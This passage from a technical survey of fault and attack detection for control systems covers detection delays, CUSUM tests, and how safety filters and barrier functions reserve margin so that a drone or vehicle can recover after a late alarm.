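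To isolate a fault, the detector must also rule out the other faults on the list. Harirchi and colleagues apply the same test to each pair of fault models. Let T_i be the number of measurements that separate fault i from the healthy system, and I_i the number that separate it from every other listed fault. The detector raises the alarm within T_i measurements. It identifies the fault within the larger of T_i and I_i, because it begins to compare faults only after the alarm.

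They calculated these limits for an air-conditioning system with a measurement every 10 minutes:

| Fault | Longest time to detect | Longest time to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Fan at half speed | 4 measurements (40 min) | 4 measurements (40 min) |
| Water pump stuck at half speed | 8 measurements (80 min) | 16 measurements (160 min) |
| Humidity sensor with a constant error | 16 measurements (160 min) | 16 measurements (160 min) |

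The pump fault takes twice as long to isolate as to detect because it can resemble the sensor fault for up to 160 minutes.

Just after the alarm, the last few measurements may mix healthy and faulty data, and such a mixture fits none of the fault models. Harirchi and colleagues therefore tried a version that discards all measurements from before the alarm and adds new ones until only one fault model still fits. This isolated the fault sooner in their simulations, but the guaranteed time limit stayed the same.

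### Inputs that reveal nothing

In the cart's formula, T grows without limit as the command u approaches zero, so a slipping wheel can't be detected while the cart is parked, however accurate the sensor. Detection also requires sustained movement in one direction. If the cart alternates between 10 cm forward and 10 cm back and loses 10% each way, the losses cancel, and the healthy and faulty positions are never more than 1 cm apart.

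T-detectability must hold for every input within the stated limits. If those limits allow standing still, the slipping wheel has no finite T, even though the detector would find it quickly on most journeys. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Distinguishability of Linear Control Systems* (2011) uses a similar worst-case definition, under which two linear systems are indistinguishable if some nonzero combination of starting states and input makes their outputs equal forever.

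One remedy is to use software such as *ZETA* (2025) to calculate inputs that separate the models. Another is to start counting later. Harirchi and Ozay consider a valve that can close fully but opens only halfway. While the pump is off, the faulty system behaves exactly like the healthy one, so no finite T exists. They then require the pump to be on when the count begins, and call the resulting property weak detectability. T is then 8 again. In their simulation, the fault went undetected for 30 samples with the pump off, and the detector found it at the first sample with the pump on.

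The valve did no harm during those 30 samples because it had no effect until the pump came on. A weak brake is more dangerous because the first command that reveals the weakness may be an emergency stop.

An attacker can cause harm while the measurements still fit the healthy model. *Conflict-driven Hybrid Observer-based Anomaly Detection* (Wang, Harirchi and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack that adds a false signal to a train's measured position. The readings remain consistent with normal driving, but the train reaches a level crossing too fast for the gate to close in time. The paper's detector detects the attack only when a trackside sensor reports the train somewhere other than its estimated position.

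### Faults that noise can hide forever

For some faults, no finite T guarantees an alarm, whatever the input. Suppose a device halves its distance from a set position between measurements, and a fault pushes it 1 cm away each time. The faulty device settles 2 cm from the set position. If the sensor errs by up to 2 cm, a reading midway between the two positions fits both models, and this can continue forever. Detection within a fixed number of measurements is guaranteed only if the push exceeds 2 cm per step. The cart had no such threshold because its losses accumulate, whereas this device keeps undoing most of the displacement. Once the device has settled, a push too small to guarantee detection displaces it by at most 4 cm, so an engineer could reserve room for the fault and do without the alarm.

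The search for T goes up one step at a time, so it never ends if no finite T exists. Harirchi and Ozay prove when the search can stop for models without noise, inputs, parameter uncertainty or limits on the state. If each of two models has n state variables and a single mode, checking T = 2n + 1 is enough. If some sequence of that length fits both models, sequences of every length do, because the two models together have 2n state variables and a further measurement after 2n + 1 adds no independent condition. Models that switch between modes have a similar cut-off, which depends on the number of modes and state variables.

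This shortcut is invalid when there is noise. The cart has one state variable, so the rule would stop the search at T = 3. With a 2 cm sensor error and a 10% loss, three readings can fit both models, but ten cannot. Proving in general that no T will work requires proving that two sets of possible behaviour always overlap, and for many switching systems nobody knows whether any algorithm can decide this.

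Harirchi and colleagues offer a practical sign instead. For each T, they calculate the smallest difference in noise that would make the two models produce the same measurements, as a share of the largest difference allowed. Detection is certain once this share exceeds 1. For the cart with a 10% loss and a 2 cm sensor, the share rises by one eighth with each additional reading. In one of their examples, it levelled off below 1 at about T = 5, which suggested that waiting longer would not help. They propose using this level as a target for better sensors, because a finite T exists if the noise limits can be brought below it.

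### What the guarantee assumes

The limit applies only to faults on the list. Because the detector tests the healthy model, it may also catch a fault that nobody foresaw, but with no limit on the delay. One entry on the list can cover a range of faults. For the cart with the 2 cm sensor, T = 10 works for any loss of 10% or more. The range has to exclude losses close to zero, because no single T is enough for every loss above zero.

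This matters when a filter's safety proof assumes a limit on the wind, because the real wind may exceed that limit by any amount. One solution is to prove the filter safe for somewhat stronger winds than the detector's model allows. Suppose the detector's model allows winds up to 1 m/s² and the filter is proven safe up to 1.5 m/s². Any steady wind beyond the filter's limit exceeds the detector's by at least 0.5 m/s², and with the 1 cm sensor the alarm comes within 0.8 s. Winds between the two limits may go undetected, but the safety proof covers them.

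Engineers may know a fault only from recorded data. In *Data-Driven Model Discrimination of Switched Nonlinear Systems with Temporal Logic Inference*, Jin, Baharisangari and colleagues (2023) build a model from such data. The model is loose enough to include the true dynamics, given limits on the noise and on how sharply the dynamics can vary. If two such models share no sequence of length T, the two real systems share none either. The looseness can make T longer but not shorter.

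The noise limits must also be right. When Tsolakis and colleagues left measurement noise out of their calculation, the detector raised repeated false alarms on a healthy ship. Limits that are too wide lengthen T, as the cart's table shows, or make it infinite. Engineers can check the limits against recorded data, but *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) acknowledges that a finite number of samples cannot prove that a model encloses everything the real system may do.

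The detector tests whole sequences, so enclosing each measurement separately is not enough either. For example, a model that represents all sensor error as a constant offset of up to 2 cm can account for any single reading within 2 cm of the true position, but not for two successive readings of a stationary cart that differ by 1 cm. To rule out false alarms, the model must be able to produce every sequence of outputs that the real system can, a property that *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) calls trace conformance.

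Finally, the fault has to last. If the cart's wheel slips by 10% only on every third step, the cart loses 3 cm in any window of ten readings. Noise can hide up to 8 cm, so a detector with this window may never raise the alarm, even though the cart keeps falling further behind. Harirchi and Ozay deal with temporary or successive faults by combining the healthy and faulty modes in one larger model, with rules about the order in which they can occur. The engineer then has to search for T again, using the combined model as the fault model.

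## What margin is needed when the alarm time is random?

If the noise is unbounded, it can by chance hide a fault for any length of time. The detector then has to wait until the evidence is strong enough to raise the alarm, so the delay is random. Engineers can still calculate the average delay and the probability that the alarm comes too late.

Suppose the drone hovers at rest beside the wall and its fallback controller can brake at b = 4 m/s². An accelerometer takes 200 readings per second, and each residual is the measured acceleration toward the wall minus the model's prediction. While the model holds, the residuals average zero with a standard deviation of σ = 4 m/s², mostly because the motors shake the sensor. A steady wind that accelerates the drone toward the wall at d shifts the average to d. For d = 2 m/s², the shift is only half a standard deviation.

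### The cumulative-sum test

A detector that tested each reading separately would be very slow. To limit false alarms to one per million readings, it could respond only to residuals above 19 m/s². With the 2 m/s² wind blowing, a residual that large occurs about once every eight minutes.

The cumulative-sum test (CUSUM), which Page developed in 1954 for factory quality control, adds up the weak evidence from many readings. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, give its steps. Let f₀ be the distribution of the residual under the assumed model and f₁ its distribution after the change. For each new residual r, the software computes the log-likelihood ratio

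ℓ = ln(f₁(r)/f₀(r))

which is positive if r is more likely after the change than before it. The software then updates a running sum W, which starts at zero:

W ← max(0, W + ℓ)

It raises the alarm when W reaches a threshold h.

With Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, ℓ = (d/σ²)(r − d/2). For the 2 m/s² wind this is (r − 1)/8, so residuals above 1 m/s² raise W and smaller ones lower it. On average ℓ is −0.125 in calm air, so W keeps returning to zero, and +0.125 in the wind, so W climbs. Without the reset at zero, W would keep falling during a long calm flight and would have to climb back to zero first when a wind began.

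### The shortest possible average delay

The average of ℓ after the change is the Kullback-Leibler divergence D between the two distributions. It measures how much evidence each reading provides on average, and it is zero if the change leaves the distribution as it was. For two bell curves of the same width,

D = d²/(2σ²)

so D is 0.125 per reading for the 2 m/s² wind.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, set a standard for comparing tests. Each test must average at least N readings between false alarms. Its score is the worst-case mean delay, which is the mean delay when the change comes at the least favourable time and after the least favourable earlier readings. For CUSUM, the worst case is a change that begins while W is at zero. Lorden proved that, as false alarms become rarer, the best achievable score approaches

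(ln N)/D readings

and that CUSUM attains it. Lai (1998), in *Information bounds and quick detection of parameter changes in stochastic systems*, extended the result to readings that depend on one another, as they do when one vibration affects several readings in a row. D then becomes the long-run average evidence per reading.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to text from language models, explains the formula by noting that the limit on false alarms requires the test to gather ln N of evidence before it stops, and that each reading after the change supplies D on average. The logarithm appears because the chance that a healthy system ever builds up evidence of h, from any given starting point, is at most e^(−h). A threshold of h = ln N is therefore high enough to keep false alarms at least N readings apart on average.

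With N = 1,000,000 readings, or 83 minutes of flight, the threshold is 13.8. The mean delay is then 13.8/0.125 ≈ 110 readings, or 0.55 s. The margin formula for a hovering drone, ½dT² · b/(b − d), gives 0.61 m if the fallback acts instantly. A reaction time of 0.1 s raises this to 0.85 m.

(ln N)/D is an approximation. Veeravalli and Banerjee compare a more refined formula with simulations of a related test, which assumes a change is equally likely to begin at every step. When the probability of a false alarm was about 12%, the formula predicted a delay of 10.3 readings and the simulations gave 6.9. When it was about 6 in a million, the formula predicted 30.2 and the simulations gave 27.6. For the drone, a standard correction for Gaussian noise shows that a threshold of 13.8 produces a false alarm only about once in 14 million readings. A threshold tuned to produce exactly one per million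 readings on average would cut the mean delay to about 86 readings and the margin to 0.37 m.

### What a rarer false alarm costs

Putting the delay into the margin formula gives

margin = 2σ⁴ (ln N)² b / (F² d³ (b − d))

where F is the number of readings per second. Each tenfold increase in N adds the same 18 readings to the delay for the 2 m/s² wind. If the drone may raise a false alarm only once in a billion readings, or 58 days of flight, the margin grows from 0.61 m to 1.37 m. If it may raise one every 10,000 readings, the margin shrinks to 0.27 m, but the drone then interrupts its inspection every 50 seconds on average.

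A better sensor helps far more, because halving the noise quarters the delay and cuts the margin to a sixteenth. Doubling the number of readings per second halves the delay if the noise in the extra readings is independent. Neighbouring readings disturbed by the same vibration add less evidence.

For a single flight, the operator may care more about the chance of any false alarm before landing than about the mean time between false alarms. *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) bounds this chance by (n + 1)e^(−h) over n readings. A 20-minute flight has 240,000 readings, so a threshold of 17.0 keeps the chance below 1%. The mean delay rises to about 136 readings and the margin to 0.92 m.

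### Weak winds can need more room

A stronger wind pushes the drone harder, but it also reveals itself sooner.

| Wind acceleration | Mean delay | Margin for that delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s² | 8.8 s | 22 m |
| 1 m/s² | 2.2 s | 3.3 m |
| 2 m/s² | 0.55 s | 0.61 m |
| 3 m/s² | 0.25 s | 0.36 m |
| 3.5 m/s² | 0.18 s | 0.46 m |

Halving the wind's acceleration cuts the evidence per reading to a quarter, so the delay is four times as long. The drone then drifts eight times as far before the alarm, because distance is proportional to acceleration times the square of time. The margin rises again when the wind's acceleration exceeds 3 m/s², three quarters of the braking acceleration, because the wind then cancels most of the braking.

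With bounded noise and a position sensor, the drone drifted 16 cm before the alarm whether the wind accelerated it at 0.5 m/s² or 2 m/s². The accelerometer does worse in weak winds because the test uses only its noisy readings of the force, not the growing displacement.

The table assumes that the old controller does not counteract the wind, but ordinary feedback usually does. Suppose the controller accelerates the drone toward its set position by 4 m/s² for every metre of displacement, with enough damping to prevent overshoot. A wind that accelerates the drone by 1 m/s² then moves it by 25 cm at most, whether or not an alarm comes. The detector still picks up the wind, because the model's prediction includes the controller's commands. But a half-trained controller may not counteract the wind reliably, so engineers can count on this effect only if they have proved it for the controller in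 use or built it into the filter.

The reserved margin must be the largest needed for any mismatch that the safety proof does not cover. If the proof covers winds up to 1 m/s² and the strongest wind considered is 3.5 m/s², the margin must be 3.3 m. If the proof covers winds up to 2 m/s², 0.61 m is enough. The margin needed falls and then rises as the wind grows stronger, so engineers need to check only the two ends of the range. Covering the weaker winds also takes some room, which reduces the saving.

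The table also assumes that the test is tuned to the actual wind, whose strength nobody knows beforehand. A CUSUM test tuned to 2 m/s² handles stronger winds well. It detects a wind of 3 m/s² after about 55 readings, compared with 49 for a test tuned to that wind. With a wind of 1 m/s², however, ℓ averages zero, so W rises only by chance, and the alarm takes about 830 readings, compared with 442 for a test tuned to that wind. The test tuned to 2 m/s² takes more than three minutes on average to detect a wind of 0.5 m/s².

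Veeravalli and Banerjee describe two tests for a mismatch of unknown strength. A generalized likelihood-ratio test computes the evidence for every possible strength and uses the largest value, while a mixture test takes a weighted average over the strengths. As false alarms become rarer, the delay of both tests approaches that of a test designed for the true strength. Both must store past readings because neither can be computed from a single running sum. Lai's versions store fewer readings because they use only a limited window of recent ones.

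### Why the mean delay does not guarantee safety

If the drone keeps a margin of 0.61 m and the alarm comes later than the mean delay, the drone hits the wall. With a threshold of 13.8, the chance of an alarm within 110 readings is about 55%, so the drone would crash in nearly half of such winds.

A different test does somewhat better at this deadline. Suppose that the detector sums the residuals of the last n readings and compares the total with a threshold. For a fixed set of n readings and a steady wind, this is a likelihood-ratio test, and no other test with the same false-alarm probability has a better chance of detecting the wind. If a calm window may trigger the alarm with a probability of one in a million, the threshold is 4.75 standard deviations of the sum. After 110 readings in the wind, the sum exceeds this threshold about 69% of the time. To raise the chance to 99.9%, the average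 shift must exceed the threshold by another 3.09 standard deviations:

(d/σ)√n ≥ 4.75 + 3.09

For d = 2 m/s² this takes about 246 readings, or 1.23 s, and the drone needs 3 m of room. It needs 16 m in a wind of 1 m/s² and 1.8 m in a wind of 3 m/s². At every wind strength, the margin is about five times the one based on the mean delay.

The CUSUM requirement was a mean of one million readings between false alarms, whereas the requirement here is a one-in-a-million probability of a false alarm in one window of readings. A detector that tests a new window after every reading repeats this risk 200 times a second, although neighbouring windows share most of their data and tend to give false alarms together. By standard approximations for Gaussian noise, testing a 246-reading window after every reading produces a false alarm about once in 13 million readings, close to the rate of the CUSUM test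 with a threshold of 13.8. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) discusses measuring false alarms both by a mean time and by the worst probability within a window of given length.

At these nearly equal rates, CUSUM has a shorter mean delay than the sliding window, about 107 readings against about 150. But CUSUM needs about 320 readings to reach a 99.9% chance of an alarm, which requires 5.1 m of margin instead of 3 m. CUSUM discards its evidence whenever W falls to zero, which can delay the alarm after an unlucky start, whereas the sliding window always keeps the last 246 readings.

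No single window length suits every wind. With a wind of 3 m/s², the 246-reading window still contains many calm readings when the alarm should sound. The alarm needs about 164 readings after the wind starts to have a 99.9% chance of sounding, and the drone needs 4 m of room, more than for the 2 m/s² wind. Adding a second, shorter window would detect the strong wind sooner but would cause more false alarms.

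With Gaussian noise, the guarantee becomes a statement about probability. Let T_d be the longest total delay that the reserved margin allows for a mismatch of size d. The detector and the margin must satisfy

P(detection delay + reaction time > T_d) ≤ δ

for every mismatch considered, at whatever time it begins and whatever the earlier readings were, as long as the detector has not already raised an alarm. If such a mismatch occurs, the system then stays safe until the fallback has recovered it with probability at least 1 − δ. The value of δ applies to one mismatch. Over k of them, the chance of at least one late alarm is at most kδ.

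### Counting late alarms as misses

Researchers in transient change detection design tests for this kind of requirement. In *Sequential Detection of Transient Changes*, Guépié, Fillatre and Nikiforov (2012) consider a change that lasts for a known, finite time, and count an alarm after its end as a missed detection. The same criterion applies when wind pushes a drone toward a wall, with T_d as the end of the change, because the time available to respond runs out even if the wind continues.

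Their later paper, *Detecting a Suddenly Arriving Dynamic Profile* (2017), minimizes the worst-case probability of a missed detection while limiting the worst-case probability of a false alarm during a chosen period. Optimizing the thresholds of a CUSUM-type test yields a finite moving average test, which raises the alarm when a weighted sum of the most recent readings is large enough. For a steady wind with Gaussian noise, the weights are equal and the test becomes the sliding window above. For a gust that builds up in a known way, the weights follow the shape of the gust. *Sequential detection of transient changes in stochastic-dynamical systems* extends the approach to systems whose state is unknown by first removing the effect of that state from the measurements.

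Tajer and Heydari's *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) presents a test that maximizes the average probability of an alarm within a set number of readings after the change, while keeping a required mean time between false alarms. The test adds up the likelihood ratios for every possible starting point within that window. The exact optimum compares this sum with a boundary that depends on the latest readings. Calculating the boundary takes so much computation that it is practical only for windows of two or perhaps three readings.

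For longer windows, Tajer and Heydari replace the boundary with a constant. They prove a lower bound on the chance of a timely alarm that holds regardless of the readings before the change. If the window is longer than (ln N)/D by any fixed percentage, this chance approaches 100% as false alarms become rarer, though the increase can be slow at realistic false-alarm rates. For the drone in the 2 m/s² wind, with N = 1,000,000, a window 10% longer than (ln N)/D has 121 readings, and their lower bound is only about 64%.

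*OT-DETECT* (2026), on detecting attacks against physical systems, bounds the chance of a late CUSUM alarm directly. If no alarm has occurred before the attack, the probability of waiting n readings or longer is at most δ when

n ≥ (θh + ln(1/δ))/c

The engineer can choose θ to make the bound as tight as possible, and c measures how clearly the attack shows in each reading. For Gaussian noise, c = θ(1 − θ)D. With the drone's threshold of 13.8 and δ = 0.001, the best choice is θ ≈ 0.37, which gives 413 readings and a margin of 8.5 m. A direct calculation for the same test gave about 320 readings and 5.1 m, so using the general formula adds more than 3 m to the drone's margin. According to the paper, a higher threshold reduces false alarms but makes late alarms more likely, so it may be impossible to meet both requirements in a short window.

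*Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (2026) bounds the detection delay for a controller that relearns a system after each alarm. It proves that if successive changes are far enough apart, then with a chosen high probability every change leads to exactly one alarm within a fixed number of steps. It uses this result to bound regret, the extra control cost of not knowing the dynamics in advance. For a safety margin, the same number of steps would serve as the detection delay, and the probability that the bound fails would have to count toward δ.

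### Detectors that adapt to a deadline

All these tests keep the same settings wherever the drone is. Far from the wall, the drone has time for a slow test with few false alarms, and it needs a quick, less reliable test only when the wall is close.

Akowuah and Kong, in *Real-Time Adaptive Sensor Attack Detection in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), apply this idea to attacks that falsify a car's sensor readings. A neural network predicts the next readings, and the detector accumulates the size of each residual minus a constant called the drift:

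S ← max(0, S + |r| − drift)

A small drift lets the sum grow quickly, which shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. While the car is moving, the system uses the fastest changes in recorded driving data to estimate the earliest time any reading could reach its unsafe range. It then looks up a drift value whose measured delay meets that deadline.

The researchers added six kinds of simulated attack to about 2.5 hours of recorded driving. Raising the drift from 0.2 to 0.8 lengthened the delay from 0.30 s to 1.40 s for a constant false offset, and from 0.42 s to 4.63 s for a replay of old data. The detector missed no attack within this range, but a drift of zero produced very many false alarms. The results conflict for an attack that changes the reading gradually. The delay table gives 1.57 s for a drift of 0.2, but in the deadline experiment, a drift of up to 0.25 reportedly met a deadline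 of 1 s.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Window-Based Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, calculate the deadline from reachable sets. They start from the most recent state estimate that has left the detection window, because an attack may have corrupted the newer ones. The algorithm then computes a set that contains every state the system could reach from that estimate under any permitted command and any disturbance within a stated bound. The deadline is the last step before this set touches an unsafe state. The detector sets its window to that length, up to a maximum, and raises the alarm if the average residual in the window exceeds a threshold. When the window shrinks, the detector also checks the readings that would otherwise drop out untested.

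The researchers compared the adaptive detector with a fixed-window detector on five simulated systems under three kinds of attack, with 100 runs of each combination. The adaptive detector missed the deadline in 96 of the 1,500 runs, and the fixed one missed it in 1,132. However, the adaptive detector raised too many false alarms in 478 runs, compared with 224 for the fixed one. It also missed the deadline in 76 of the 100 runs in which an attack delayed the readings of a turning vehicle. In a test with a small car travelling at 4 m/s, the researchers added 2.5 m/s to its measured speed. The adaptive detector raised the alarm at the next step, but the fixed detector, with a window of 30 steps, responded only after the car had reached an unsafe speed.

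Shortening the window without changing the threshold causes more false alarms because an average of fewer readings is noisier. The drone's test averages 246 readings and raises the alarm when the average residual exceeds 1.21 m/s². If the window shrinks to 50 readings with the same threshold, the test has about a 92% chance of detecting the 2 m/s² wind within 0.25 s, but the probability of a false alarm in a calm window rises from 1 in a million to about 1 in 60. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the test would miss more winds. Setting the window equal to the deadline therefore ensures that the test finishes in time, but not that it detects the change.

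Both designs count the time until the system may reach an unsafe state. A drone needs an earlier deadline because it must still have room to brake. The enclosure should therefore remain inside the recoverable set, and the reaction time must also be subtracted from the deadline.

The designs also address false sensor readings, which don't change the machine's dynamics. If the dynamics do change, the disturbance bound in the reachability calculation has to include the mismatch, or the calculated deadline may be too late. For a drone 1 m from the wall, the calculated deadline to start braking is 0.71 s if the calculation allows for wind accelerations up to 2 m/s², but the drone has only 0.41 s if the wind acceleration is 3 m/s².

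## How does a safety filter keep room for a late alarm?

A safety filter can keep the reserved margin free by moving the edge of the permitted states inward. Instead of keeping the barrier function h at zero or above, the filter keeps it at c or above, where c is the reserve. Its condition becomes

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h − c)

and the states with h ≥ c form an inner level set of the barrier function.

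The reserve must be at least the largest drop in h that any mismatch considered can cause during the total delay T. Since h may have fallen to zero by the time the fallback controller takes over, the states with h ≥ 0 must be those from which that controller can recover after the change, not those that were safe under the old model.

For the drone by the wall, a suitable function is

h = p − v²/(2(b − d))

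where p is the distance to the wall and v the speed toward it. With brakes of b = 4 m/s², a wind of d = 2 m/s² and a delay of 0.5 s, h falls by 0.5 m if the drone starts at rest and by 1.5 m if it starts at 1 m/s. A filter that permits speeds up to 1 m/s therefore needs c = 1.5 m, and a hovering drone then has to stay 1.5 m from the wall although 0.5 m would do. An engineer can regain this room by letting the reserve grow with speed. With c = 0.5 + v, the inner set matches the margin formula for the moving drone exactly.

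Digital filters need a small reserve of this kind even when nothing goes wrong, because they hold each command until the next measurement. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, derive several conditions that keep the system safe between measurements taken T seconds apart. In its least restrictive setting, the best of them is

rate of change of h ≥ −h/T + ½ηT

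where η limits how quickly the rate of change can worsen. The right-hand side reaches zero at h = ½ηT², so from there on the filter permits no further fall. For η = 2 m/s², that is 0.1 mm with measurements every 10 ms and 25 cm with measurements every 0.5 s. An older condition needed a margin proportional to T, which is much larger at short intervals. In simulations of a wheeled robot avoiding an obstacle and a spacecraft turning, the new conditions allowed the task to succeed in cases where the older one prevented it. All these margins assume that the model stays correct and only the next command is late.

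### Sets that stay safe for p steps

In *Fault detection via output-based barrier functions*, Luca Ballotta and three colleagues use the barrier function to detect the fault as well. Their detector computes h directly from each sensor reading, without estimating the full state. (They define the function with the opposite sign; here h stays positive inside the safe set.) The detector raises the alarm when h falls too fast between time steps k and k + 1:

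h(k) − h(k+1) > α(h(k)) − β

The constant β allows for noise. If the noise stays within the limits used to calculate β, a healthy system never triggers the alarm. A fault that does not bring the system closer to danger may not trigger it either. The detector is designed this way so that harmless faults do not interrupt the machine.

To leave time for a response, Ballotta and colleagues look among the inner level sets of h for a p-fault-tolerant set, from which no permitted combination of faults and disturbances leads to an unsafe state within p steps. They choose h and c to solve this problem:

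maximise the volume of the set h ≥ c, such that

- h < 0 at every unsafe state
- without noise, the healthy system satisfies h(k+1) ≥ h(k) − α(h(k)) + 2β
- starting anywhere in the set h ≥ c, h stays at zero or above for p steps under every permitted fault and disturbance

The set's volume is hard to compute, so the algorithm maximises the radius of the largest ball around the normal operating point that fits inside the set. It finds a polynomial h for a given c, enlarges the ball, adjusts c to the worst fault, and repeats. The search for h is a convex problem, which standard solvers handle reliably. The full problem is not convex, so the result may not be the largest possible set, and the set may be empty if the permitted faults are too strong.

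The p steps cover the action after detection, such as switching to a more robust controller. They do not cover the detection delay, because the guarantee holds only if the system is still in the inner set when the test fails. The alarm uses up one of the steps, since the test for step k needs the measurement from step k + 1. If the fallback needs three steps to act, p should therefore be at least 4, and the system must still be recoverable by then.

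### Leaving the inner set without an alarm

The paper's first example has two state variables, and every state more than 3 units from the origin is unsafe. The permitted faults push the state by up to 0.2 per step. With α(h) = 0.0001h, β = 0.1 and p = 1, the algorithm returns an inner set of h ≥ 1200. (The paper prints this margin with a minus sign.)

At h = 1200, the alarm condition allows a fall of 0.12 − 0.1 = 0.02 per step, so a fault can carry the system out of the inner set without an alarm. The permitted fall shrinks to zero as h approaches 1000. A fault that always stays just within the limit takes about 6,900 steps to bring h down to 1100, and never brings it to 1000.

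Some of the permitted faults can do this. In the direction of the point (2.7, −1.1), the healthy system returns to the origin so slowly that a push of 0.11 per step can hold it almost at the unsafe states. A slightly stronger push moves it outward as slowly as needed. If the fault then jumps to its full strength, the p-step guarantee no longer applies. The value c = 1200 allows for a single faulty step that lowers h by almost 1200, which is more than a system at h = 1100 has left.

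The gap closes if α(c) ≤ β. The system then fails the test whenever the sensors show it leaving the inner set. The example narrowly misses this condition, with α(c) = 0.12 and β = 0.1. Another solution is to monitor h itself and raise the alarm as soon as the measurements no longer prove that the system is in the inner set. *Barrier Pairs for Safety Control of Uncertain Output Feedback Systems* (2022) takes a similar approach. Its detector uses partial measurements to calculate how close to the edge the system could be, allowing for bounded errors in the model, and activates a safety controller when needed.

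### Faster alarms, but more false ones

Ballotta and colleagues simulated the two-variable system for 100 steps from each of 150 starting states. After 30 steps, they introduced a fault that made the second variable grow by 10% per step instead of shrinking by 10%. They compared their detector with a common one based on a Kalman filter, which estimates the state by combining the model's predictions with measurements. That detector raises an alarm when the residuals over ten steps are implausibly large. They also tested both detectors on a nonlinear system.

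| System | Noise | Detector | False alarms | Missed detections | Mean delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Gaussian | Kalman filter | 1.5% | 27.5% | 18.4 |
| Linear | Gaussian | Barrier function | 12.9% | 9.8% | 2.8 |
| Linear | Uniform | Kalman filter | 97.5% | 0.04% | 1.0 |
| Linear | Uniform | Barrier function | 10.1% | 0.25% | 1.1 |
| Nonlinear | Gaussian | Kalman filter | 0.5% | 47.9% | 29.9 |
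| Nonlinear | Gaussian | Barrier function | 25.1% | 35.1% | 1.9 |
| Nonlinear | Uniform | Kalman filter | 9.3% | 57.8% | 25.3 |
| Nonlinear | Uniform | Barrier function | 9.6% | 43.7% | 3.1 |

Under Gaussian noise, the barrier detector was much faster than the Kalman-filter test but raised far more false alarms. Lowering the Kalman-filter test's threshold would also make it respond sooner, so the comparison does not show which detector is faster at an equal rate of false alarms. The rates probably count time steps rather than runs, because 0.04% is less than one run in 150. Many of the barrier detector's misses came from runs where the state diverged too slowly to become unsafe.

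The 10.1% false-alarm rate under uniform noise is surprising because the theory rules out false alarms when noise is bounded, as uniform noise is. The likely reason is that β = 0.1 is far too small. The healthy system stands still at the origin, so the second condition of the design problem requires α(h) ≥ 0.2 there, and therefore h ≥ 2000. Since h must drop to zero by three units away, it falls on average by at least 667 per unit of distance. A disturbance of 0.01, which the simulation included, can therefore change h by almost 7 in one step. A β large enough to cover this would require a different h and c. The simulated fault also exceeded the permitted strength of 0.2 whenever the second variable was larger than 1. The experiments therefore show how the detector performs in practice but do not test its guarantee.

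In a third simulation, of three connected water tanks, one inflow jumped to its maximum. The alarm came 100 steps later, while the water levels were still close to normal and well within the permitted deviation of 10 cm. At the stated 0.01 s per step, that is a delay of 1 s, although the paper gives 0.1 s.

### Attacks on a drone's motors

In *Control barrier function based attack-recovery with provable guarantees*, Garg, Sanfelice and Cardenas (2022) consider an attacker who can set some of a machine's motors to any value within their range. Their detector has no access to the commands the motors are actually following, so it estimates the rate of change of h from two values measured a short time τ apart. If the second derivative of h is at most η in magnitude, this estimate is wrong by at most ητ/2. In the basic version, the detector checks the estimate at the edge of the safe set, where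 h = 0, and raises the alarm unless the estimated rate of increase is at least ητ/2.

The paper states that this detector has no false negatives. The claim covers only "adversarial" attacks, which the paper defines as those that can force the system out of the safe set whatever the other motors do. Taken literally, this definition excludes every attack from which the system could always recover, but the proof applies to any attack that brings the system to the edge of the safe set with h about to fall below zero. The alarm then comes at the edge at the latest. The claim does not limit how long after the start of an attack the alarm can come, and it does not rule out false alarms. An attack that never brings the system to the edge can go undetected.

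After an alarm at the edge, any delay in the response would break safety, so Garg and colleagues start testing earlier, at the edge of a shrunken set h ≥ c. Between h = c and h = 0, a healthy controller may still let h fall, provided it does so more slowly as h gets smaller. They assume that it can keep the rate of fall below kh for some constant k. If h fell at exactly that rate from c, it would be c·e^(−ks) after s seconds, and its rate of fall would be

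kc·e^(−ks)

The detector raises the alarm when h falls faster than this limit, allowing for error in the estimate. The permitted falls add up to exactly c over all future time, so an attack that stays within the limit never quite uses up the reserve. But it does use up room that the response may need, leaving only 37% of c after 1/k seconds at the limit. The paper does not calculate c from the response delay, and its safety proof assumes that the recovery controller acts as soon as the alarm sounds.

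Garg and colleagues simulated attacks of up to 0.934 s on one motor of a 4.5 kg quadrotor hovering at 5 m. The drone had to stay above the ground and tilt no more than 0.3 radians (17.2°). For the tilt, they chose k = 0.1 per second and a reserve that starts at 14.9°. An attack at the limit would use only 9% of this reserve in 0.934 s, but a drone already rotating at 1 radian per second crosses it in 0.04 s.

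The drone stayed near its intended height and within the tilt limits with the detector, but crashed without it. A controller that always assumed the motor was under attack crashed the drone even when there was no attack. Guarding against every fault all the time can demand more than the machine can deliver. Filters that enforce safety for many models at once can have the same problem. A detector lets the machine use its full abilities until it needs the cautious controller.

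However, the safety theorem does not apply to this simulation. It requires that, throughout the reserve, the unaffected motors can stop h from falling whatever the attacked motor does. The simulation's barrier functions depend on height and tilt but not on how fast these are changing. The motors can change the drone's rotation speed only gradually, so a drone that enters the reserve while tilting quickly will tilt further under any command. The function for the drone by the wall avoids this problem by including the speed.

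### How many seconds are left?

A scheduler that knows only that the system is 40 cm inside the safe set cannot tell whether a 50 ms computation will finish soon enough. It needs the remaining time that Malik derives from the barrier function. If h can never fall faster than α(h), the system needs at least

remaining time = ∫ ds/α(s), from s = 0 to s = h

to reach the edge. This quantity falls by at most one second per second, so a computer can use it like a countdown.

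Here α is the fastest that h can fall before the controller is updated, whereas in a filter's condition it is the fastest fall that the filter permits. The filter's α is zero at the edge, but this α must stay above zero there. With α(h) = kh, for example, h would take forever to reach zero and the integral would be infinite.

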